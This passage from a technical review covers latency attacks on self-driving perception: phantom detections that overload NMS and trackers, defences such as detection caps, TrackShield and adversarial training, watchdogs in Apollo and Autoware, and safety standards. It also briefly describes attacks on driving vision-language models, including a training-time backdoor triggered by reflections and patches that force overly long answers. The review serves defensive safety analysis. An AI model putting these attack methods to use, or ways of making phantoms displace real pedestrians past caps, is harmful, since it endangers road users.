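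Its method of counting collisions is useful for studying camera attacks too. The total of 105 collisions was 39 higher than normal, but only 17 of the 105 involved a vehicle that had acted on attacked information. The other 22 extra collisions could have come from changes in the surrounding traffic. A combined attack left the total at the normal 66, even though seven of those collisions were associated with the attack. Researchers therefore need to trace each collision back through the messages and commands that led to it. The camera studies had no collisions in their normal runs, which makes the comparison simpler but suggests that their traffic was much less varied.

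### From open-source stacks to commercial fleets

All the collisions in these studies happened in simulators. Muller and colleagues had a real autonomous vehicle for their projector tests, but for safety reasons they didn't test collisions with it.

Open-source stacks are a sensible place to start because other researchers can inspect them, but they may differ considerably from the software in a commercial fleet. For example, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis may use different models, computers and settings from the public version of Apollo, so a crash in the public version doesn't show that the robotaxis have the same weakness.

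Companies also use different sensors. Waymo's robotaxis combine cameras with lidar and radar, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras. DetStorm's clear-weather result suggests that this difference could determine whether a delayed camera leads to a collision or to hard braking. A camera-only car is closer to the conditions in the Pix2Seq study, but an attacker would need a completely different attack unless the car used the same kind of detector.

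A fleet operator can also keep its detector secret, which makes an attack harder because these attacks generally fail on models they weren't made for. Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker could buy or rent a car and reverse-engineer its perception software, and they cite earlier work that did this with Tesla's Autopilot. This is plausible for a car anyone can buy, but it would be harder with a robotaxi that the company keeps. Either way, the attacker might have to start again each time the company retrained the detector.

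## Limiting the work an image can cause

If a stage accepts at most 50 boxes, an attacker can't make it run longer than 50 boxes can take. In tests on a Jetson AGX Orin, limits of this kind brought attacked pipelines back to nearly their normal speed, but the pipelines still missed real objects. One defended tracker met almost every deadline, but in a separate accuracy test it found only 28 of 12,075 real objects.

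### Where the limit has to go

Suppose an attack gets 10,000 boxes past the confidence filter, and the software has a cap of 300. An emission cap applies after NMS, so NMS still processes the whole list, which contains about 50 million pairs. An admission cap keeps only the 300 highest-scoring boxes before NMS starts, which leaves at most 44,850 pairs. Both caps limit what the tracker receives in each frame, but only the admission cap limits the work NMS does.

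An emission cap could also save time in NMS if the program stopped once it had kept 300 boxes, since it would then make at most about 3 million comparisons. The Ultralytics code doesn't stop early, according to the survey by Gu and colleagues.

Admission caps are harder to set because the list still contains duplicates when it reaches NMS. If the detector draws ten boxes around every car, 300 boxes cover only 30 cars. *Can't Slow me Down* argues against fixed limits on the number of objects because a high limit lets phantoms through and a low one may reject real objects in a crowded scene.

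Neither cap stops lost tracks from accumulating over many frames. The tracker needs a separate limit on how many tracks it compares and a way to delete old ones.

Software can also limit the time spent on NMS directly. The Ultralytics code skips the remaining images in a batch once NMS has run for too long, but those images then have no detections.

### A cap in front of the tracker

In *TrackFlood*, Gu and colleagues placed an admission cap between the detector and the tracker. The cap passes on only the detections with the highest confidence. They also tried a version that divides the image into a grid and accepts at most three detections from each region.

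The table shows the results with ByteTrack and a universal perturbation at 8/255. Times are for the detector and tracker together, as a multiple of the clean time. The last column shows the share of detections the cap lets through when there is no attack.

| Detector | Limit on detections | Time under attack | Clean detections kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | None | 1.08 | 100% |
| RT-DETR | 40 | 1.07 | 97% |
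| RT-DETR | 20 | 1.06 | 70% |
| RT-DETR | 10 | 1.01 | 42% |
| RT-DETR | 3 per region | 1.04 | 33% |
| YOLO26 | None | 1.17 | 100% |
| YOLO26 | 15 | 1.16 | 100% |
| YOLO26 | 10 | 1.10 | 95% |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 1.03 | 67% |
| YOLO26 | 3 per region | 1.09 | 88% |

The cap works, but there was little delay to remove. RT-DETR and ByteTrack take about 17 milliseconds on a clean frame, so a cap of 10 saved just over a millisecond and discarded 58% of the normal detections. For YOLO26, a cap of 5 saved less than a millisecond and discarded a third of them. Neither pipeline was missing deadlines at this perturbation strength. A cap should help more against the stronger perturbations that did cause missed deadlines, but the team didn't test it on those.

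The share of detections kept is also a crude measure of how much a cap harms perception, because Gu and colleagues counted detections without checking which were real. RT-DETR produced almost four times as many detections as YOLO26 on the same frames, and some of the extra ones may have been mistakes or things that don't matter to a driver. A low cap might remove only those, or it might remove a distant pedestrian.

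The regional cap is meant for attacks that scatter phantoms across the picture. With RT-DETR, it kept fewer clean detections than the cap of 10, yet the attacked pipeline ran slightly slower than with that cap. This could be because real traffic clusters in a few regions, where the regional cap discards much of it, while scattered phantoms also fill normally empty regions.

An attacker who knows about the cap can try to make phantoms outrank real objects. Suppose the limit is 10 and the detector finds a car with a score of 0.92, a cyclist with 0.81 and a half-hidden pedestrian with 0.45. If the attacker adds a dozen phantoms that score 0.55, the tracker receives the car, the cyclist and eight phantoms, but not the pedestrian. Without the cap, the tracker would have received the pedestrian's detection a few milliseconds late.

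Gu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and tested the cap only against an attack that did not take the cap into account. They mention exempting safety-critical types of object, such as pedestrians, from the limit, but warn that attackers could exploit the exemption. Attackers could, for instance, create phantom pedestrians. A regional cap would stop phantoms elsewhere in the image from displacing the real pedestrian, but three phantoms detected with high confidence in her region would be enough to displace her.

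### Caps inside the tracker

*TrackShield*, by Gu and colleagues, applies the limits inside ByteTrack, where the tracks accumulate. ByteTrack matches boxes to tracks in three rounds, the first for confident boxes, the second for low-scoring boxes and the third for tracks it hasn't yet confirmed. Before each round, TrackShield limits how many tracks and boxes can take part. In the main test, the limits were 24 tracks and 20 boxes in the first round, 4 and 19 in the second, and 2 and 4 in the third. The tracker therefore compares at most 480 + 76 + 8 = 564 pairs per frame, however many phantoms the attack creates.

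Two other controls start only when the tracker's workload becomes abnormal. The software records six numbers, including the size of the pool and the share of boxes that are matched, and compares them with their usual ranges. One abnormal frame triggers a limit of 15 new tracks per frame. Three abnormal frames out of five trigger pruning, which deletes every track that meets at least two of three conditions: it is less than three frames old, it has matched fewer than two boxes, or its confidence is below 0.3.

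The team tested the defence against the *SlowTrack*-style attack that had slowed the tracker to about 140 milliseconds.

| Condition | Average tracks in pool | Tracker time (ms) | Whole pipeline, P99 (ms) | Frames over 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no defence | 20.5 | 3.3 | 41.4 | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.9 | 190.9 | 100% |
| Attack, new-track limit and pruning only | 365.0 | 44.2 | 94.6 | 100% |
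| Attack, matching caps only | 489.7 | 12.6 | 58.4 | 79.6% |
| Attack, all three | 1.8 | 6.3 | 48.8 | 0.7% |

The caps reduced the delay most, but the pipeline also needed pruning to meet the 50-millisecond limit. With the caps alone, the pool of tracks kept growing throughout the test, because this version of ByteTrack never deletes an active track that the cap excludes from matching. Those tracks no longer add to the matching work, but the tracker must still store them and predict their positions.

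On five other videos, the full defence made the attacked tracker 24 to 27 times faster. The defence itself took about a millisecond per frame, with or without an attack.

The pool of 1.8 tracks is a bad sign, because the clean video had about 20. Pruning deletes every new track, real or not, because a new track has had no time to collect matches. Existing tracks disappear more slowly. In a separate run, the real tracks gradually stopped matching, and each expired 30 frames after its last match. The pool was down to one or two tracks within about 130 frames, or just over four seconds at 30 frames a second.

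With the defence, the attacked tracker reported only 36 false objects, but it found 0.2% of the real ones, compared with 32% without the defence. When the team changed the pruning rule to spare new tracks, the tracker still missed more than 95% of the real objects, so pruning can't be the only cause. Phantoms probably filled most of the places the caps allowed.

An almost empty list of objects may be more dangerous than a cluttered one, because the car may not brake for objects missing from the list. Gu and colleagues argue that prompt but degraded output gives other safeguards a chance to respond, whereas a stalled tracker leaves the car acting on old information. They don't claim to restore accuracy.

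On clean video, the defence at its default setting lowered MOTA, the tracking accuracy score, only slightly, from 57.57% to 56.51%. A more sensitive setting treated almost every normal frame as an attack, and the score fell to 17.43%. The team also set the limits using clean frames from the test video. If the limits were set on a quiet road instead, the car could discard far more real objects at a crowded junction.

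The defence may give an attacker an easier target. On the one video where the attack had barely worked, the defence still cut the pool to 4 tracks in a scene that normally had about 41. Gu and colleagues describe this as possible over-suppression. If they are right, an attacker wouldn't need to cause a long delay, because a small disturbance could make the defence remove the tracks of real objects.

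Even an attacker who knows everything about the caps can't push the matching work beyond them. But the team didn't test attacks designed to avoid the abnormality check or to overload steps the caps don't cover. Re-identification is an obvious target because it runs before TrackShield's caps apply. A cap in front of the tracker would limit that work, so it would complement TrackShield.

### Keeping phantoms off the list

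Caps would do less harm if phantoms scored lower than real objects or never passed the confidence filter. The simplest way to try to filter phantoms out is to raise the threshold, but Ma and colleagues found that this didn't stop *SlowTrack*, and in the DetStorm tests it also removed real objects. Attackers can make phantoms score well above the threshold they expect, as *TrackFlood* does with RT-DETR.

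Another option is to alter the image slightly before it reaches the detector, to disrupt the attacker's pattern. Schoof and colleagues changed the height of each image at random and cut NMS time by up to 90% on an attacked version of YOLOv5. But an attacker who expects such changes can account for them when computing the pattern. A survey by Gu and colleagues describes an attack on a system that sends difficult images to a cloud server. There, attackers who planned for the image changes defeated all twelve defences of this type. Nobody appears to have tested whether random resizing still reduces NMS time when the attacker plans for it.

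### Training the detector on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the detector instead. Researchers attack it repeatedly during training and adjust its weights so that it gives the right answer anyway. *Can't Slow me Down* adapts this to latency attacks by setting a target for the number of boxes, based on the speed of the hardware:

NMS time = *a* × *C*² + *b* × *C*

Here *C* is the number of boxes entering NMS, *a* depends on how fast the GPU compares boxes, and *b* depends on how fast data moves between the GPU and the CPU. The budget is the largest *C* that lets the detector finish before its deadline.

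For example, if the network takes 13 of the 33 milliseconds available, NMS can use the other 20. If 5,000 boxes take 5 milliseconds and moving data takes almost no time, 10,000 boxes take 20 milliseconds, so the budget is 10,000. A GPU four times slower at comparing boxes has a budget of 5,000. (The solution printed in the paper must contain a mistake, because it gives a smaller budget when there is more time available.)

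The researchers found that phantoms appear more easily in the background than on top of real objects. They therefore concentrate the training attacks on the background, which also reduces the detector's accuracy on real objects less. Leaving larger areas out of the attacks preserves more accuracy but allows more phantoms, so they choose a size that keeps the average number of boxes during an attack within the budget.

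The supplement to *Can't Slow me Down* gives times, in milliseconds per frame, for the small versions of YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 after conversion to TensorRT.

| Detector | Computer | Clean | *Overload*, standard detector | *Overload*, retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | Jetson Xavier NX | 30.8 | 418.5 | 31.0 |
| YOLOv5 | Jetson Orin NX | 19.2 | 87.7 | 19.9 |
| YOLOv5 | RTX 4070 Ti Super | 6.3 | 28.6 | 6.3 |
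| YOLOv8 | Jetson Xavier NX | 42.2 | 45.7 | 40.3 |
| YOLOv8 | Jetson Orin NX | 18.2 | 21.7 | 18.1 |
| YOLOv8 | RTX 4070 Ti Super | 2.9 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

Retraining removed nearly all of the delay but made the detector much less accurate on driving images. On the BDD driving dataset, YOLOv5's score on clean images fell by almost a third, from 50.7 to 34.6. The paper's discussion focuses instead on a dataset of everyday photographs, where the same detector lost only 4.4 points. Two older adversarial training methods did about as badly on BDD, with clean scores of 34.0 and 33.8.

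Retraining YOLOv8 lowered its clean score on BDD from 53.4 to 39.3, which is hard to justify by speed alone because the attack added at most 3.5 milliseconds in these tests. The better reason to retrain is that, unlike any of the caps, it keeps the detector finding real objects during an attack. Under *Overload*, the standard YOLOv8 scored 5.7 on BDD and the retrained one scored 36.0.

The benefit of retraining also depends on the strength of the attack. In tests of YOLOv5 on the everyday photographs, the retrained detector was slightly less accurate than the standard one under the weakest attacks, which had an L2 limit of 10, but more accurate at limits of 30 and above.

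Retraining, unlike a cap, doesn't guarantee anything about a particular frame, because the budget applies to the average number of boxes. All three attacks tested were older than the defence, and the training used faint perturbations of 1/255. The tests didn't include projected patterns or printed patches, which can change the picture far more. The budget also covers only NMS, so a detector could stay within it and still send the tracker hundreds of phantoms.

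Retraining and caps might work well together. If retraining lowered the phantoms' scores, a cap that ranks boxes by score would discard more phantoms and fewer pedestrians. None of these papers tests the combination.

### Detectors with a fixed running time

An attack image can't slow down a network that does the same amount of work for every image, but such a network can still be too slow. In a test described in the supplement to *Can't Slow me Down*, RT-DETR took roughly 150 milliseconds per frame on a Jetson Orin NX, however few objects the image contained. The optimised version of RT-DETR in *TrackFlood* was far faster, running on a more powerful computer.

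Designs that save time by skipping unimportant parts of an image lose this protection. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, an attack called *SlowFormer* uses a patch covering as little as 2% of the image to push such networks towards their maximum amount of computation. Another attack, *DeSparsify*, increased the computation by 44% to 100%. The network can't do more work than it would if it skipped nothing, so if engineers check that it meets its deadlines at that full amount of work, an attack can only take away the time saved by skipping.

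End-to-end driving networks go further than detectors with a fixed running time by turning camera images directly into a path or steering commands. If such a network always receives the same number of pixels and produces the same number of values, an attacker has no list of boxes to lengthen. None of the perception attacks tabulated in Gu and colleagues' survey targets such a network. The protection would weaken if the network also kept a growing list of objects from earlier frames. An altered image could still make the network steer the wrong way.

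### Driving models that write text

Some newer driving models are vision-language models, which take images as input and produce text, such as a description of the scene followed by a decision. They generate this text one token at a time, so an attacker can delay the answer by suppressing the end marker, as in the attack on Pix2Seq.

The survey by Gu and colleagues describes one such attack on driving models. The attacker plants a backdoor during training, and a certain pattern of reflections in the camera image later makes the model write an abnormally long answer. The survey confirms that this increased the running time but gives no figure. A stranger at the roadside can't carry out this attack, because it requires interfering with the model's training.

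Other attacks work on models that nobody has tampered with, though they were developed for general image and video models. *Verbose Images* made four models take roughly 2 to 24 times as long to answer. *VLMInferSlow* needs no knowledge of the model's weights, but its largest increase in latency was only 115%. *VidDoS* may be the most relevant to a moving car, because its one fixed patch works on a continuous video stream without being recalculated. It increased latency more than 15-fold on three video models. These figures are second-hand, from the survey, and they don't show whether the patterns would still work when projected or printed on a poster.

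Limiting the answer's length protects this kind of model better than an emission cap protects NMS, because every token the model doesn't write saves a step of computation. At 20 milliseconds per token, a 200-token answer takes 4 seconds, and a 30-token limit reduces that to 0.6 seconds. How much an attacker can gain depends largely on the gap between the normal length and the limit, so a high limit leaves the car exposed.

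A strict limit on output length can cut off the driving decision if the model explains its reasoning first. An attacker who knows the limit could make the model use it up describing the scenery. Designers could avoid this by having the model output the path as a fixed number of values before any explanation.

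## What the vehicle does when perception is late

A late list of objects doesn't cause a crash if the car detects the delay in time and slows down, relies on another sensor or stops. Apollo and Autoware, the open-source stacks from the crash tests, both include software for this. But the default limits on delay in their documentation are a second or longer, while attacks on recent hardware mostly added a few tenths of a second or less. Vehicle safety standards cover parts of the problem, but none appears to mention adversarial slowdowns by name.

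### Noticing the delay

The camera's driver software can stamp each frame with its capture time, and every later stage can copy that time into its output. The planner can then calculate how old its information is. If the list of objects is 1.1 seconds old and a cyclist was moving at 5 metres per second, she may be 5.5 metres from her listed position. The planner can predict her new position, leave more room or reject the list. This fails if a stage replaces the capture time with its own finishing time, because an old result then looks new.

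A timestamp can show that a result is late only after the result arrives, but a watchdog timer can detect the delay while the system is still waiting. Each completed cycle resets the timer, and if it runs out, it raises an alarm. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that writes common software specifications, defines a similar check called "alive supervision" in *RS HealthMonitoring*. A program signals each time it passes a checkpoint, and a monitor compares the timing of the signals with a minimum and a maximum.

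Whether a monitor catches the attack depends more on its limits than on its mechanism. A tracker that handles 30 frames a second should signal the monitor 15 times in half a second. Under the attack on the Jetson AGX Orin, at about 176 milliseconds per frame, it would signal two or three times. A monitor that requires at least 12 signals in that period would catch the slowdown, but one that requires only one signal, to check that the program hasn't crashed, would not.

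Very strict limits cause false alarms. In the *TrackFlood* test where 7% of frames missed the deadline, a car that reacted to every miss would have reacted about twice a second. Most of those misses came from a stage that is slow even without an attack.

### Why ordinary scenes give the wrong limit

Engineers base such limits on the worst-case execution time (WCET), the longest a program can take on a given computer with any permitted input. They can calculate a bound from the program's code and a model of the processor if they know the maximum number of times each loop can repeat. Calculating a bound is difficult for a GPU, because its manufacturer may not publish enough detail to model it. Or they can time the program on many recorded scenes and add a margin to the longest time.

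If the busiest recorded frame has 100 boxes and 100 tracks, the tracker has 10,000 pairs to compare. An attacker who sends ByteTrack 500 boxes per frame could create up to 7.5 million pairs, which is 750 times as many and more than any ordinary margin would cover.

Recording more traffic doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker chooses scenes deliberately. If one frame in a billion were that crowded in ordinary driving, a camera would record one about every 9,300 hours and engineers might reasonably ignore it, but an attacker could produce one whenever the attack works. Statistical methods that estimate rare delays from recorded ones have the same weakness, since they assume future scenes will resemble past ones.

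In their survey, Gu and colleagues use "worst case" only for a maximum that someone has proven or exhaustively characterised. They point out that most attack studies only find inputs that require heavy computation by experiment. The longest delay reported in a paper is therefore no safer as an upper limit than the longest delay measured in traffic, because a better attack might exceed it.

*TrackFlood* (Gu et al.) examines whether admission control can restore a bound on worst-case execution time (WCET) after an attacker has inflated it. If the system caps the number of boxes and tracks a stage can accept, engineers can fill the stage to that limit with artificial boxes and measure how long it takes to run. They still have to allow for delays from other programs that use the same processor and memory.

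### Apollo's Monitor and Guardian

The documentation for version 3.0 of Apollo, an old release, describes two safety modules. Monitor checks the hardware and the other software modules. Guardian sits between the control software and the network that carries commands to the brakes and steering. It normally passes the commands on, but if Monitor detects a failure, Guardian blocks them and stops the car.

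According to *Guardian 安全守护模块*, a Chinese-language guide to Guardian's code, Guardian runs every 10 milliseconds and enters safety mode when Monitor reports a serious problem or sends nothing for more than 2.5 seconds. It then releases the throttle, straightens the wheels and applies the brakes at 25% for a soft stop or 50% for an emergency stop. These percentages are brake commands, so they don't correspond to a fixed deceleration.

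In the original design, Guardian would brake gently if the ultrasonic sensors worked and detected no obstacle, and hard if they didn't respond. According to the guide, the current code ignores the sensors' readings until developers realign the hardware, so Guardian brakes hard only if Monitor requests it. One trigger for hard braking in version 3.0 was the driver failing to react within 10 seconds of a warning. At 50 km/h, a car travels 139 metres in that time.

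The 2.5-second limit applies when Monitor sends no messages. Guardian could act much sooner if Monitor reported a perception fault, but Monitor has to recognise the fault first. Apollo's published camera check reports an error if it finds no camera message, but doesn't test the message's age. Later versions also collect end-to-end latency statistics and check how often modules send data. The configuration determines which modules Monitor checks and which faults count as dangerous enough to stop the car.

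In Apollo, camera overload therefore has different symptoms from camera failure. During a latency attack, the camera keeps sending frames and the tracker keeps running, so only a check on the timing of perception's output would reveal the problem. In the *SlowTrack* simulations, Apollo crashed in 95% of the attacked runs. Either Guardian was off, Monitor didn't recognise the delay, or the car didn't brake hard enough in time. Guardian's settings definition leaves it off by default, but the supplied configuration file turns it on.

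### Autoware's chain of alarms

Autoware's documentation describes a longer chain of alarms. The *topic_state_monitor* checks how often messages arrive on a topic, which is a named stream of messages, such as lists of detected objects. It reports a warning if messages arrive too rarely, and an error if they arrive far too rarely or stop. *Diagnostics* arranges these reports in a graph, so an error in the camera can put perception, and then autonomous driving as a whole, into an error state.

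Autoware's *mrm_handler* then selects a minimal-risk manoeuvre, a way of bringing the car to a safer state when it can't continue normally. It chooses based on the diagnostics, because a fault may also disable one of the manoeuvres. Autoware's *System diagnostic graph* tracks whether a comfortable stop, an emergency stop and pulling over are each available. According to Autoware's *Fail-safe*, the standard launch configuration uses only the two stops. A comfortable stop can escalate to an emergency stop, in which the car brakes as hard as possible, but an emergency stop can't change back to a comfortable one.

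The default settings in Autoware's topic state monitor would miss many latency attacks. The monitor warns if a topic falls below one message every two seconds and reports an error if it falls below one every ten seconds. It also reports an error if messages stop for more than 1 second. The attack on the Jetson would still produce 5.7 results a second, far above both minimum rates. Even *SlowTrack*'s 1,082 milliseconds per frame on SORT would meet the minimum rates and exceed the timeout by only 82 milliseconds, and the monitor could miss some of these gaps because it checks every 100 milliseconds. A vehicle developer can set stricter limits for each topic, and should do so for perception.

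A second tool, Autoware's *pipeline_latency_monitor*, adds up the processing times of a chain of steps and uses timestamps to match each step with the one before it. Its default limit is also 1 second, and exceeding it produces only a warning. The tool depends on each step to report its own processing time, so it can't detect a slow frame until the slow step has finished.

Adding up the running time of each processing step can miss the time that frames spend in a queue. Suppose the Jetson pipeline queues every frame from a 30-frame-a-second camera. Under attack, it finishes the thirtieth frame when that frame is about 4.3 seconds old, but the running times for that frame still add up to only about 0.18 seconds. A timestamp from the camera would show the frame's true age.

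*Design Overview*, an older document from the Autoware developer TIER IV, proposed a time limit for the whole path from the sensors to the brakes and tied it to the car's reaction distance. This limit would have addressed the danger more directly than a limit on each topic, but the document marks the design as not yet implemented.

### One attacked sequence against the clock

ISO 26262, the main standard for failures in a car's electronics, defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The car has to detect the fault and reach a safe state, or at least a safe emergency mode, within this interval.

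In a hypothetical case, a car is travelling at 50 km/h when the vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals a stationary obstacle 30 metres away. An attack begins at that moment, and SORT takes 1,082 milliseconds to process the first frame that shows the obstacle. The car can brake at 6 m/s², so it needs 16.1 metres to stop. After 1 second, before SORT has finished processing the frame, braking can no longer prevent the collision, so it makes sense to end the interval for this sequence at that point.

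| Time since the frame | Event | Distance left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The camera captures the obstacle | 30 m |
| 0.1 s | A 100-millisecond watchdog would raise the alarm | 28.6 m |
| 1.0 s | Last chance to stop in time; Autoware's default timeout expires | 16.1 m |
| 1.08 s | The tracker finishes the frame | 15.0 m |
| 2.16 s | A car that hasn't braked hits the obstacle | 0 m |

Suppose the brakes respond 0.3 seconds after an alarm. With the 100-millisecond watchdog, the car starts braking at 0.4 seconds and stops with about 8 metres to spare. With Autoware's default timeout, it starts braking at 1.3 seconds at the earliest and hits the obstacle at about 25 km/h. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s² instead, it hits the obstacle at 43 km/h.

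A shorter delay can also use up the interval without triggering an alarm. On the Jetson, each attacked frame takes 0.18 seconds. If the tracker needs six sightings to confirm a new object, as one source recommends, it confirms the obstacle after 1.06 seconds. None of Autoware's default limits would detect this, because no single frame takes close to a second. A watchdog for latency attacks therefore needs to account for the time to confirm an object as well as the time per frame.

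### Standards and regulations

Most of the relevant standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They are voluntary, but manufacturers use them to show that they have designed a car responsibly. The UN regulations come from WP.29, a vehicle-rules forum at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). They bind manufacturers in countries that apply them, including the EU's members and Japan, but not in the United States.

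| Document | Issuing body and status | Relevance to a latency attack |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, functional safety | ISO; second edition, 2018 | Time to handle faults; estimates of software running time |
| ISO 21448, safety of the intended functionality | ISO; 2022 | Limits of sensors and algorithms that work as designed |
| ISO/PAS 8800, safety and AI | ISO; 2024 | Errors and weaknesses in AI components |
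| ISO/SAE 21434, cybersecurity engineering | ISO and SAE International; 2021 | Assessing the risk of deliberate attacks |
| UN Regulation 155, cybersecurity | UNECE; in force since 2021 | Managing cyber risks, including denial of service |
| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | UNECE; in force since 2021, later amended | Collision avoidance, self-checks and controlled stops |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | UNECE; draft approved by a working party in January 2026 | Evidence that the whole automated system is safe |

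Under the UN timetable, the last of these was due for a final vote in June 2026 and to take effect in early 2027, so no manufacturer had to comply with it by October 2026.

No single standard clearly covers latency attacks. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but an overloaded tracker may be working as its programmers intended. If they specified a deadline that it misses, engineers could still treat the delay as a design fault. ISO 21448 covers systems that can't handle a situation even though nothing has broken, such as a camera blinded by low sun. A detector that reports nonexistent objects fits that description, but the standard excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the safety analysis to AI components, so a manufacturer can set requirements for their robustness and response time, but it doesn't set a maximum delay for a detector.

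ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks and requires manufacturers to identify threats and rate how feasible and harmful each would be. One rating method considers the time, expertise, equipment and inside knowledge an attacker needs, and how long the opportunity lasts. By that method, a projector attack would probably seem hard to carry out against a secret detector, but it would seem easier against a parked car running Autoware with a public one. The result depends on whether the analysts consider slowing the tracker a possible form of attack.

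Regulation 155 comes closest to naming latency attacks. Its list of threats includes denial of service, such as sending a vehicle so much useless data that it can't work normally, but a latency attack doesn't send extra data. Manufacturers must also consider relevant risks that aren't on the list, so an inspector could ask about latency attacks, though the regulation doesn't prescribe a test for them.

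Regulation 157 comes closest to setting a time limit. When another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than:

closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the formula gives 1.18 seconds, which is the time needed for braking plus 0.35 seconds. The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. An extra delay of 137 milliseconds would use about two fifths of the 0.35 seconds, and an extra second would exceed it. This rule limits the reaction time of the whole car, but approval tests use ordinary traffic. The regulation also requires that cyberattacks not impair the system, which manufacturers show by complying with Regulation 155.

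### Whether to stop

A car that can no longer reliably detect what is around it shouldn't continue at full speed, so the obvious response is to stop. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets minimum requirements for minimal-risk manoeuvres and covers two simple types, a straight stop and a stop within the lane. Apollo's Guardian straightens the wheels, so its response resembles a straight stop. On a bend with a radius of 100 metres, a car that straightened its wheels at 50 km/h would drift about 1.3 metres outwards if it braked hard. If it braked gently at 2 m/s², it would drift about 11 metres and leave its lane.

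Braking hard also puts the traffic behind at risk. Suppose another car follows 14 metres behind at the same 50 km/h, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both cars brake at 6 m/s², the second car hits the first, because it covers almost 21 metres before it starts to brake. If the first car brakes at only 2 m/s², the driver behind has enough time to stop, but the first car needs 48 metres to stop, which is too far to avoid an obstacle 30 metres ahead. The car needs up-to-date perception to determine which danger is greater.

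Even a slow manoeuvre can go wrong if the car's software misinterprets the situation. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. No latency attack was involved, but the case suggests that pulling over may not be safe when perception is unreliable.

A reliable fallback also makes it easier for an attacker to halt cars. The attacker only has to exceed the watchdog's limit for long enough, whereas causing a crash requires delaying perception just as a hazard appears. A stricter limit reduces the delay needed to stop a car. A 100-millisecond limit would have prevented the crash in the example above, but it would also let the Jetson attack stop a car on an empty road. A projector beside a busy junction might hold up every passing car in a fleet that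 uses the same detector, including cars in the path of an ambulance.

If a car stops whenever its perception is late, an attacker can force it to stop, but there are easier ways to stop a robotaxi. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco did it by putting traffic cones on the bonnets. An attacker who already has a projector and the right detector weights could do more damage by causing a collision, so a manufacturer should generally accept the risk of a forced stop, except where stopping is itself very dangerous, such as on a fast motorway or a level crossing.

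In a degraded mode, the car could respond to a short delay by slowing down and leaving a larger gap, and stop only if the delay continued. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h cuts the braking distance at 6 m/s² from 16.1 to 5.8 metres. A gradual response also makes false alarms less disruptive. But the car should require a period of normal operation before it speeds up again. Autoware's fail-safe state returns to normal once the fault clears, so an attacker who turned the pattern on and off might make a car brake and accelerate repeatedly.

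Autoware also lets other programs request a minimal-risk manoeuvre. A tool that detects an attack from its effects, such as a sudden rise in the number of unmatched tracks, could request one to slow or stop the car before a timeout expires.

### Emergency braking and other sensors

A separate emergency braking system can help if it has its own sensor and processor and can apply the brakes directly. A system that uses the delayed object list provides no independent protection, and one that runs its own program on the overloaded computer may still be late. Emergency braking systems also have to avoid braking for harmless objects, so they often intervene only when a collision is close, which may reduce the speed of the impact without preventing it.

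How much lidar and radar help depends on how the software combines them with the camera. If the software waits for every sensor, a slow camera delays the combined result. Apollo 3.0's documentation instead describes asynchronous fusion, which combines measurements as they arrive because the sensors run at different rates. Radar readings arrive every 10 milliseconds and lidar scans every 100, so the car could still brake for an obstacle while the camera software was busy.

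The other sensors can't replace the camera completely. Neither radar nor lidar can detect whether a traffic light is red, and radar often has difficulty distinguishing a stationary car from a bridge or road sign. Bad weather can also remove the protection these sensors provide, as rain did in the DetStorm simulation.

Lidar software can also be attacked. In *SlowLiDAR*, Liu, Wu and colleagues altered the cloud of points that a lidar records and significantly increased the running time of six popular detection pipelines. They report that the changes were imperceptible. An attacker would still have to slow the lidar and the camera at the same moment, with a different method for each. A pattern projected on a wall, for example, changes the camera image but has little effect on the distances a lidar measures. Using both sensors therefore makes an attack harder, even though each is vulnerable.

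Cars that share perception data by radio have a similar weakness. In *CP-FREEZER*, the attacker uses one car to send data that makes another car's detector propose enough boxes to overload NMS. With one common method of combining the data, the average number of boxes entering NMS rose from 44 to 1,236. *CP-FREEZER* reports that latency increased by more than 90 times its normal value.

The attacker receives the victim's data one frame late, so the attack uses both cars' movements to estimate what the victim will see next. Camera attackers have not solved this problem. The attack counts as a success if a frame takes longer than 1.5 seconds to process, a threshold based on research into times to collision. The tests measured processing time, not whether the car crashed.

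Slow data can do more harm here than missing data. If an attacker jammed the radio, the receiving car would fall back on its own sensors and lose only the extra range. In a latency attack, a car that processes its own sensor data together with the shared data would get even its own view of the road late. It could still fall back on its own sensors if it processed their data separately and discarded shared results that exceeded a short time limit.
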